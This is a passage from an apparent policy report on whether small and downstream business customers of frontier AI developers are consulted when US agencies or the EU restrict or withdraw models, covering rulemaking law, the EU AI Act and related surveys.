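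The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Two other cases suggest that subscribers have better prospects when they complain about what a company sold them than about how it makes decisions. A judge dismissed the antitrust claim in a suit by ChatGPT users who said that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But a magistrate judge allowed subscribers to continue a case alleging that Anthropic had misled them about how much use its most expensive plans allowed, as Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports.

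Even a victory would leave out most of the firms discussed here. The proposed class consists of subscribers, but the contract-review company pays for an API. The law practice buys from that company, and a 1977 Supreme Court decision generally bars indirect buyers from claiming damages under federal antitrust law. Subscribers who favour a slowdown could normally leave a class seeking damages but often could not leave one seeking an injunction, so the four plaintiffs might represent people who disagree with them.

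The court could forbid an agreement between companies, but it could not give customers a role in the next negotiation or write a rule on notice. If Congress enacted Amodei's plan, the plaintiffs would have no antitrust claim against a slowdown that the law required.

### When the developer asks the questions

Developers speak for their users when it suits them. During the June shutdown, Anthropic cited Fable's users in its objection, and most of them wanted what Anthropic wanted. Its interests were less aligned with those of users seeking a full refund.

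For its Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. AI companies and the federal government, which do most of the negotiating over frontier rules, were among the least trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies and 20% trusted the federal government, compared with 43% for independent experts.

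Anthropic's survey used a large sample weighted to match the population, and the company published a result unfavorable to itself. But it also chose the questions and linked the findings to its own policy proposals, including a government power to recall dangerous models. The 71% of respondents who want the government involved in AI did not necessarily have that power in mind. The published results compare people by party, education and use of AI, but not by whether they own a business.

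Anthropic also used an automated interviewer to survey 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) describes the survey and dozens of focus groups, and commits the company to reporting publicly what it does about people's concerns. Such interviews can reveal problems that a multiple-choice question would miss. But they are a poor guide to how common those problems are, because participants volunteered and people who had stopped using Claude were not included.

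People have a say when their answers can change a decision, or when the person deciding must at least explain why they did not. Anthropic's promise to report its actions partly meets the second condition, but the company decides which concerns to act on and nobody can appeal. It went further in a 2023 experiment, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The company later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude.

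Anthropic published the Public Record on June 12, 2026, the day it withdrew Fable. The respondents had given their views on AI in general, but customers had no part in the decision on that withdrawal. They had more influence in July, when Anthropic twice extended subscribers' access to Fable amid complaints. Complaining worked because Anthropic was free to change its plans, which it would not have been under a government order.

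### Users who want the tools and a slower pace

An advocate for small users would need to know what they want, but they do not agree. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll from July 2025, 60% said they used AI at least sometimes to look for information. If that share has not fallen, at least 24% of adults are in both groups, which means that at least two in five of these users think AI is developing too fast.

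Support for slowing down looks weaker in the Public Record, where 27% put it among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity. The questions measure different things, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still care more about making companies liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%).

Integrated users, Anthropic's term for the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home, would probably suffer most from a withdrawal. They were much less likely than others to want development slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved, about the same share as in the general public. An organisation that opposed all frontier rules on their behalf would misrepresent most of them.

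The survey also found that about a fifth of people who worried about becoming dependent on AI, and about a third of those who did not, said losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives. Together, they make up roughly a quarter of Americans. The figure dates from late 2025 and is probably higher now.

Small-business owners have answered fewer questions of this kind. The NFIB found in 2025 that 24% of small employers used AI, while the US Chamber of Commerce found that 58% of small businesses used generative AI. The gap suggests that the two surveys sampled different kinds of firms or used different questions about AI. Both covered mainly which tools owners used and what worried them about technology and its costs. Neither helps much in predicting whether the owner of a two-person law practice would accept a worse AI tool for checking leases for two years in exchange for a lower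 risk of disaster, or how much notice that owner would want before losing the current one.

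## Do US consultation rules count firms that are only indirectly affected?

A federal agency must publish a proposal and invite comments from anyone before it adopts most binding rules, so the contract-review company can comment without joining an association or going to court. Another law requires agencies to study what their rules would cost small businesses, but courts apply it only to businesses that a rule binds. The federal government used neither procedure when it took Fable and Mythos away from customers in June 2026.

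### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure, known as notice and comment:

1. Congress passes a law that gives an agency power over some subject.
2. The agency drafts a rule. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
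4. Staff read the comments and may change the proposal. If the changes go beyond anything the public could have expected, the agency has to ask again.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
6. People and companies that the rule harms can challenge it in court, for example by showing that the agency ignored an important problem.

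The company would benefit even if nobody read its comment, because the proposal would give it advance notice. A rule that withdrew a model this way would usually be public for months before it took effect, whereas Fable's customers had a few hours' notice.

### The extra duties toward small firms

At step three, the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires an agency that has to publish a proposal to also publish an analysis of the proposal's effects on "small entities", a term that covers small businesses, small non-profits and small local governments. The agency estimates how many small entities the rule will apply to, describes what they would have to do, and considers alternatives that would cost them less. It publishes a second analysis with the final rule.

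The agency can skip both analyses by certifying that the rule will have a "significant economic impact" on few or no small entities. Agencies do this routinely. *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Connor Raso, 2015) found that agencies completed the analyses for fewer than one rule in ten.

The Office of Advocacy, a semi-independent office within the Small Business Administration, monitors whether agencies comply. Its head, the Chief Counsel for Advocacy, can also file comments on behalf of small firms.

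Congress strengthened the act in 1996 by letting small entities sue agencies that break it. The amendment also created review panels at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and Congress added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010. Each panel is made up of federal officials from the agency, OIRA and the Office of Advocacy, with small firms as advisers. The firms see the agency's plans before the public does, and the panel has 60 days to report what they said.

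The contract-review company would probably never advise such a panel. None of the three agencies is an obvious regulator of frontier models, and the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable, is not one of them. An agency that uses certification to avoid the main analysis also does not need to convene a panel.

### The electricity customers who did not count

In 1981 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) proposed to change when utilities could charge for power plants they were still building. Its 1983 final rule let them earn a regulated return on up to half of their investment in unfinished plants. Customers would pay more at first, but FERC expected them to pay less later.

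Many of those customers were small cooperatives and towns that bought power wholesale and resold it. Like companies that buy API access, they depended on a large supplier for an essential input. A federal rule was about to change the price of that input, and they sued, partly because FERC had not analysed how the rule would affect them as small entities.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the customers in *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985). They had argued that Congress wrote "significant economic impact" without limiting it to direct impact. The Small Business Administration had taken the same view before FERC and wanted the effects on retail customers counted too. But the court reasoned that the analysis must estimate how many small entities the rule "will apply" to and describe their compliance work, and that neither task makes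 sense for a firm the rule does not bind. It concluded that an agency can certify a rule that will not significantly affect a substantial number of the small entities subject to it.

They also thought that tracing every indirect effect through the economy would be "a very broad and ambitious agenda", which Congress would have debated before imposing. Their reading of the text is fair, but it fits the law's purpose less well, because a small firm can lose as much from a supplier's higher prices as from filling in forms.

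The wholesale customers still benefited from the ordinary procedure. FERC had studied the effect on their bills anyway and expected an average initial increase of 3.57%. It dismissed the customers' own study, which predicted 8.7%, as unrepresentative. The court then sent part of the rule back because FERC had not properly addressed the risk of a "price squeeze", in which a utility charges its wholesale customers more while competing with them for retail business. A developer that sells both API access and its own legal software could do the same to the contract-review company.

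A customer that the Regulatory Flexibility Act doesn't cover can still comment, and the agency has to answer any serious point it raises. But the act doesn't require the agency to find such customers, count them or look for an alternative that would cost them less. That help would matter most to a ten-person company with nobody to write comments.

### Five developers and 20,000 customers

Suppose the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring five large developers to test their models and withdraw any failing model within 30 days. Testing would cost each developer $10 million, or $50 million in total. The withdrawals would force 20,000 small software companies to move to other models. A hurried move would cost each company $116,000, or $2.32 billion in total.

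The rule applies to five companies, all of them large, so the department would not have to count any small entities and could certify the rule without publishing any analysis.

That matters because an agency uses the analysis to look for cheaper alternatives. If a longer deadline gave the customers time to test replacements and reduced the cost to $36,000 each, they would save $1.6 billion in total. But the department would not have to consider that option for their sake unless somebody raised it in a comment.

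An agency might still count the $2.32 billion in a different analysis. Since 1993 an executive order has directed agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules for the whole economy, including firms those rules do not bind. But the order does not require the small-entity analysis, and companies cannot sue to enforce the order. The Office of Advocacy also encourages agencies to consider foreseeable indirect effects as good practice, but they do not have to.

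### When a rule reaches through the supplier

Later decisions have mostly followed *Mid-Tex*. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001), the same court considered emission limits for plants that burn hazardous waste. Small firms that produced the waste expected to pay more for disposal, but the court held that the EPA did not have to analyse the effect on them, because the limits applied only to the plants.

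*Aeronautical Repair Station Association v. FAA* (2007) had the opposite outcome. The Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to ensure that everyone who maintained their aircraft was tested for drugs and alcohol, including subcontractors' employees. The agency argued that it was regulating only airlines. The court held that the rule also imposed duties on subcontractors and ordered the agency to analyse the effects on small ones.

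If a frontier rule made developers withdraw a model, their customers would not count. Customers probably would count if the rule required each of them to check its users' citizenship before sending an API request, even if the rule was addressed to the developer. The contract-review company therefore has more procedural protection against new paperwork than against losing the model its product runs on.

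A downstream company would also have to raise its objections during the rulemaking. *Regulatory Flexibility Act Shepardizing* (2000), a list of cases compiled by the Small Business Administration, includes a 1997 decision in which a court refused to hear an argument under the act because nobody had adequately presented it to the EPA during the rulemaking. A company that first heard of a rule when it lost access to the model it uses might be too late to raise such an argument in court.

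### A bill that would count customers

The *Prove It Act* (2026), a House bill, would add indirect costs to the analysis. Under the House Small Business Committee's version, an agency would have to describe, where feasible, the reasonably foreseeable costs to small entities that buy from, sell to or otherwise do business with the companies it regulates. The contract-review company closely fits this description. The law practice buys from the contract-review company rather than from a developer, but the general wording could still cover it.

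Small firms, or organisations representing them, could also petition the Chief Counsel for Advocacy to review an agency's certification. The Chief Counsel would have 10 days to decide whether the petition deserved a full review and 30 days to complete the review, which would include a meeting with the petitioner and the agency. If the Chief Counsel found a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, the agency would have to do the analysis.

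The bill would require agencies to describe indirect costs in the analysis, but an agency that certifies its rule does not have to write one. The bill does not state that indirect costs count when the agency decides whether to certify. A court might well decide that they do, since the judges in *Mid-Tex* interpreted the certification by looking at the contents of the analysis, which the bill would change. But those contents would still include the phrase "will apply", on which the judges relied.

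If an agency refused to cooperate with a review, the bill would penalize it by exempting small entities from its final rule. This would not help API customers either, because a rule that binds five large developers does not apply to those customers in the first place. The developers would still have to withdraw the models.

Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican, argued for an earlier version in the House in December 2024. She cited a finding that agencies ignored or underestimated small firms' costs in 75% of rulemakings (Congressional Record's *Prove It Act of 2024*). Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, replied that large companies could use the petitions to block safety rules, since any group claiming to represent small businesses could file one. He also pointed out that the Office of Advocacy was short of money and would get no more for the extra work.

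Nadler's worry about petitions has some basis. The bill would require a petitioning organisation to give its corporate status and explain its interest in small firms, but not to name its funders. ACT, which gets more than half of its money from Apple, could therefore petition on behalf of small software companies without disclosing that funding. This is a reason to require petitioners to disclose their funders, but it does not undermine the case for counting customers.

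The House passed the earlier version, according to *Finstad-Led Prove It Act Passes in the House Committee on Small Business*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, but it did not become law. Trade groups urged another vote in a February 2026 letter published by NSSGA, the association of stone, sand and gravel producers. The last action the U.S. House of Representatives lists for the current bill is from May 4, when the Judiciary Committee reported it with its own replacement text. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, and the Democrats who then take control are less likely to revive it.

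### Do comments and panels change rules?

Business comments seem to have some effect on final rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and nearly 1,700 comments on them. They classified comments by whether the writer wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, then checked which way the final rule had moved. Final rules tended to move in the direction businesses wanted, but other commenters had no comparable influence. The effect was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

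This is encouraging for the contract-review company only if its suppliers want the same thing. A frontier developer and a ten-person customer are both businesses, so we can't tell from the result which of them an agency would follow when they disagree. The study also measures only association, and agencies may have planned some of the changes before they read the comments. The rules studied were everyday regulations that drew about 55 comments each, whereas a frontier AI rule would probably attract thousands.

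Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), which examined comments on 11 rules at three agencies, had found less bias. Businesses sent most of the comments on many rules, but they often disagreed with each other, and the agencies did not consistently favour them. Large changes to the rules were rare. The sample is small, but the finding about disagreement is plausible and matters here, because AI developers and their customers might well want different things from a rule.

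Companies can also lobby OIRA while it reviews a draft rule. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 1,500 rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes during the review. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. OIRA will generally meet anyone who asks, including a small software company, but the company has to know that the review is happening and spare somebody to attend.

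There is less evidence on panels. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the first five panels (four at the EPA and one at OSHA) in *Implementation of the Small Business Advocacy Review Panel Requirements* (1998). Officials and small-firm representatives generally thought the process was worthwhile, though some of the representatives wanted the panels to meet earlier and to give them better materials and more time. This suggests small firms can give useful advice when an agency asks for it, but five panels with no comparison group cannot show how much the advice changed the rules.

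### Restrictions that need no comment period

None of this applies when an agency is exempt from notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and lets an agency skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency. The Regulatory Flexibility Act applies only when an agency has to publish a proposal, so its protections usually don't cover exempt rules either.

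Export controls have a broader exemption. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department's functions under the main export-control law are, with narrow exceptions, not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described a similar exemption in the export law of the time. The exemption makes sense when the government needs secrecy and speed to stop a shipment of missile parts, but Congress had little reason to consider downstream users such as lawyers who check leases with AI.

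In the June 2026 directive, an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the department cited a provision that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, according to Harvard Law Review. That provision, also in the U.S. Code, lets the department impose these controls by informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include a comment period.

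In their June letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, four House members asked whether the department had followed this process and whether it would invite comments before applying the control to other developers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

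It is hard to see how the department could rely on the emerging-technology provision without that process. The department could argue that an interim control is meant to come before it, or that the other regulation it cited, on military-intelligence users, was enough by itself. In 2018 the department asked for comments on controlling broad categories of technology, including AI, but nobody then could have commented on withdrawing a model that lawyers and programmers were already using.

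A customer has few ways to enforce the process. According to MLex, Legion LegalTech alleged in its lawsuit that the directive violated the Administrative Procedure Act and two laws on export controls and emergency powers. The exemption is a serious obstacle to the first claim. The claim that the department exceeded its powers is stronger, because courts can still review whether an agency has the statutory authority it asserts, according to a Lawfare article on chip exports. A win on that claim would establish that the department could not issue the directive under export law, but it would not give customers a right to comment next time.

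Voluntary arrangements avoid the notice-and-comment procedure because they are not binding rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) puts the mechanism in the June executive order in this category. The President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and agencies can issue non-binding policy statements without asking for comments. If an agency treats a voluntary framework as compulsory, a court may decide that it is a rule and should have gone through notice and comment. But the developers, who are in the best position to bring such a case, have to keep working with the officials who review their models.

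A company's own pledge, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research, involves no agency at all.

| Form of restriction | Must the government invite comments? | Must it analyse effects on small API customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule that binds only large developers | Usually | No |
| Agency rule that also gives API customers duties | Usually | Yes, if the impact is significant and affects enough of them |
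| Export-control letter to one developer | No, apart from the disputed process for emerging technology | No |
| Voluntary testing framework | No | No |
| Developer's own pledge | No | No |

### What the 2026 proposals provide

The government has not published the details of its testing framework or any way for customers or small firms to comment on it.

The sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill does not mention a specific right to comment for customers or small firms either. They could still comment on the safety rules that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write, because notice and comment would apply by default unless the bill excluded it. But Congress would impose the ban on superintelligence and the initial pause, and it does not have to consult anyone before it passes a law, so small firms would have to make their case to legislators before the vote.

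The bill's breadth could help small firms when the later rules are written. Its prohibitions cover any person or entity that deploys a banned system, so a small software company might be directly regulated and therefore counted. Amodei's plan exempts companies well behind the frontier. That spares the same company the compliance work, but it also means that an agency carrying out the plan could certify that its rules affect no small entities.

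## What voice has the European Union given small and downstream firms?

The EU's AI Act gives small and downstream firms more rights on paper than the American rules and proposals do. If the contract-review company sells its product in Europe, the developer of its model must give it information, and the company can complain to a regulator if the developer doesn't. Small firms also have places on an official advisory forum. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can have a model taken off the European market without first hearing from the companies that depend on it.

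| Article | What it provides | Who can use it | Influence over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Information about a model | Companies that build on the model | None |
| 62 | Advice, training and priority in test schemes | Small and medium-sized enterprises | Almost none |
| 67 | Places on an advisory forum | Members appointed by the Commission | Advice, mostly on request |
| 89 | A right to complain about a developer | Companies that build on the model | Can prompt an investigation |
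| 93 | A power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission | Customers have no formal part |
| 99 | Lower maximum fines | Small and mid-sized firms | None |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It extended the lower fines in Article 99 to more firms and left the other five articles unchanged.

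### What a developer must tell its customers

Frontier models belong to a wider category that the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must write and update documentation for companies that plan to build on it. The European Commission lists this among developers' basic duties, together with a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

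An annex sets the minimum contents of the documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and some information about the training data. Developers can leave out trade secrets. The contract-review company could use the documentation to compare Opus with a possible replacement, but the annex does not require a retirement date. Article 53 also gives customers no rights over price, speed or notice.

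Article 53 could matter more when a developer changes a model quietly, as Anthropic did when it weakened Fable 5 for some customers in June 2026. Documentation that omits such a limit arguably fails the article's standard that customers should have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), but a developer that did the same now would be taking a legal risk.

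The law practice has no right to the documentation, because it does not build an AI system. It has to ask the contract-review company.

### Complaining about a supplier

Article 89 lets "downstream providers" complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Downstream providers are companies that put a model into an AI system they supply. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a web page published on 31 July, explains how to complain. The company fills in a form, shows that it qualifies, describes the alleged breach, and emails the signed form to the AI Office. It then receives a reference number.

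The channel covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These articles deal with documentation, copyright and training data, and for the most capable models they also deal with risk assessment, serious incidents and cybersecurity. A company cannot use the channel to complain that its supplier raised prices or cut it off for competing, so Windsurf could not have used it when it lost access to Claude.

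A ten-person company would also have to accuse the supplier of its most important input under its own name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the developer can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a case. The Commission promises confidentiality and can redact business secrets, but a developer could often work out from the facts who had complained, and Article 89 does not forbid the developer from dropping that customer.

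A complaint gives the company some influence because it can start an investigation, but the company has less control over what happens next. If a complaint leads the European Commission to open proceedings, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to let the complainant comment before closing them without a decision against the developer. A complainant has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings. The complaints page also gives no deadline for a reply, whereas the AI Office must reply within four months when a national regulator asks it to examine an AI system.

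According to a recital on Springlex, a site that republishes EU law, the AI Act allows complaints in order to support the AI Office's monitoring. They serve more to inform the regulator than to give the customer a remedy.

It is unclear whether any downstream firm has complained yet, because the Commission's page gives no figures and the AI Office handles complaints confidentially. Few companies are likely to risk complaining alone.

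Small users have a different way to complain. If the law practice used ChatGPT directly, it could complain to the AI Office through a general tool for AI systems whose maker also developed the model. A complaint about the contract-review product would go to a national regulator. In both cases the practice would have to allege a breach of the Act, so it could not complain merely because it had lost a useful tool.

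### Taking a model off the European market

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has begun to mention this power in public. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German news article. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so European customers could not learn from it whether the models they used were under discussion.

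So far the Commission appears only to have asked questions. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents and what they had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to use its full range of powers if necessary, including removing models from the market.

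Developers have a right to be heard before regulators act against them. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, which normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

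Ten working days is far more than the 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic in June. But the Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. In that case, the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

None of these procedures requires the Commission to hear the developer's customers, warn them or give them time to switch to another model. Customers can write to the Commission anyway, and EU law requires it to act proportionately, so it should weigh the harm to them when it chooses between a restriction and a full recall. It could also invite their views during the structured dialogue without any change in the law. Attackers might learn from a public invitation that a model had a serious flaw before the developer had fixed it. The AI Office could reduce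 that risk by asking a few customers in confidence, but it would have to choose them, and large companies would be the easiest to find.

A customer would also struggle to challenge a withdrawal in court. Under the EU treaties, a company can usually contest a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns it directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged a decision addressed to the German government. The Court of Justice refused to hear the case because anyone can start importing clementines. Anyone can also open an API account, so the contract-review company would probably fail the same test. American small firms have a similar problem under *Mid-Tex*, although that case concerned an agency's duty to study costs, not the right to sue.

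Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that builds a model into a product and sells it in Europe can count as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the European market. If the contract-review company kept using the model for European clients, it could then owe the AI Office technical documentation for a model it did not make.

### Who wrote the code of practice

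The Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, although signing does not create a legal presumption that they do. In practice, the code influences what downstream businesses receive.

The AI Office opened the drafting with a meeting in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, among them model developers, downstream companies, trade associations, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. The office divided the work among four groups:

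- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing the most serious risks;
- technical measures against those risks;
- how developers should govern them internally.

Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts, and participants commented in writing and at online meetings. The groups were divided by subject rather than by type of participant, so downstream companies had no group of their own.

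Developers had additional access to the chairs through separate workshops. The AI Office announced these workshops publicly, explained that the code was addressed mainly to developers, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. The Act had already given developers a larger role. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while downstream providers and others "may support the process".

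The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first was an outline with many open questions, and the second added detail and performance indicators. In the third, they reduced the code to 18 commitments and added a standard form for documenting models. They also made it optional for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act criticised this change. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, had 12 commitments.

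Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl objected to the process in April 2025. They argued that developers had privileged access and had used it to weaken the code. They reported that other participants had much less contact with the chairs and often had to type questions into an app and hope that enough people voted for them. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels.

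That reply is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. The Commission's original explanation was a better defence, since people who have to carry out a commitment know things about it that others don't. But downstream companies also know things that developers don't, such as which missing details make a product fail. It is harder to show that the workshops caused the later changes. Developers wanted a shorter code and got one, but they were also lobbying in public, and the US government was pressing the EU to relax its rules.

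The final code helps downstream companies get information from developers. Developers that sign it must publish a contact point for requests, and must normally answer within 14 days when a customer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act. Developers prefer to disclose less, so their interests conflicted with those of downstream companies. However, the Act had already set the minimum contents of the documentation, which limited how far the drafters could favor either side.

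Companies that signed the code still have regular access. The European Commission's web page *AI Advisory Forum* reports the fourth meeting of a "Signatory Taskforce" for them. Downstream businesses that did not sign have to rely on the advisory forum itself.

### The forum with places for small firms

The forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and its commercial members must be balanced between small and medium-sized enterprises and other companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 67*. In June 2026, the Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Their terms last two years, and they can serve a second.

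The balance requirement in Article 67 is based on a company's size, not its position in the supply chain. A small company that trains models counts the same as a small company that buys access to them, and Airbnb would count as a large undertaking even though it depends on other companies' models. The Commission could therefore meet the requirement without appointing any member who would lose a product if a frontier model became unavailable.

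The forum has met twice. It first met online on 19 June, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, a permanent member (FRA, 2026). At the second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted their rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial interests, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial ones. Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed members on enforcement and that smaller groups discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

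Choosing a co-chair from a company like Starkdata is a good sign for smaller firms, but a co-chair has to speak for all the commercial members, including large ones. The forum also has little power to set its own agenda, because it gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, asks for them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission has to consult the forum when it requests technical standards or drafts its own specifications in their place. This gives the forum real influence, since those standards can affect what a small firm has to build and document. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult the forum before withdrawing a model.

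The Commission was also slow to set up the forum. ECNL, a non-profit law centre with a member on the forum, notes in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the selection ended nine months after applications closed. The forum therefore had no part in shaping the Digital Omnibus. ECNL also worries that the forum could become another lobbying channel for AI businesses, since only 36 of its 174 members represent registered non-profits. Small downstream firms have reason to share this concern, because most of the businesses on the forum may not be like theirs.

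### What the Digital Omnibus changed

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its statement *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* that the Commission discussed the Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives. ACT, the app association, did get a hearing, and its *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) lists what it "asked for and got". Small firms had a voice in this case, though partly through a group that depends on funding from Apple.

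The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It mostly makes compliance easier:

- "Small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, now get several concessions that only smaller firms had before, including simplified technical documentation.
- All small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies can use a simpler quality management system, which used to be reserved for microenterprises.
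- The main rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.
- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI knowledge, only to take measures to support it.

The law practice clearly benefits only from the change to the rule on staff knowledge, which it has to follow because it uses AI at work. The simplified paperwork helps the contract-review company less than the company might expect, because most of it is for duties that apply to high-risk uses. The Act's list of those uses covers AI that helps judges interpret the law, but probably not a tool that helps a lawyer check a lease.

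The lower fines also help only firms that have broken a rule. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with €2 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €60,000. The Omnibus gives small mid-caps the same treatment, which cuts the maximum for one with €100 million in turnover from €15 million to €3 million. This change does not cover prohibited practices, for which such a company could still have to pay up to €35 million.

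artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 62* offers small firms practical help, beginning with priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test an AI system under a regulator's supervision. But the Omnibus gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to have a sandbox running, so in some countries small firms do not have one to use yet. The article also requires member states to help small firms take part in writing technical standards. Only this provision could give them influence over a rule, and only if they can spare someone to attend the meetings.

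A less noticed amendment could improve a downstream company's position with its supplier. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components and made breaches punishable by fines. A startup that screens job applicants could try to include notice of a model's retirement in that agreement, although a small customer will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest, and it would not help the contract-review company unless that company moved into a high-risk business.

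## Which small firms do size and computing thresholds exempt?

The contract-review company has almost no duties under the frontier AI laws of the United States and Europe, or under the main bills before Congress. The heavier rules apply only above certain amounts of computation, revenue or spending, and a ten-person company that buys API access is far below all of them. However, its suppliers are above them, and if a regulator orders a supplier to withdraw a model, exempt customers lose it too.

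### How a computing threshold works

A computing threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

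Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. It also separates companies that train large models from almost everyone else. An H100, an older Nvidia chip, performs perhaps 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, the run costs about $21 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

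The contract-review company might fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. With 10²¹ FLOP, it could fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on about 120,000 leases. This would cost about $2,000 at the same price.

### Where legislators have drawn the lines

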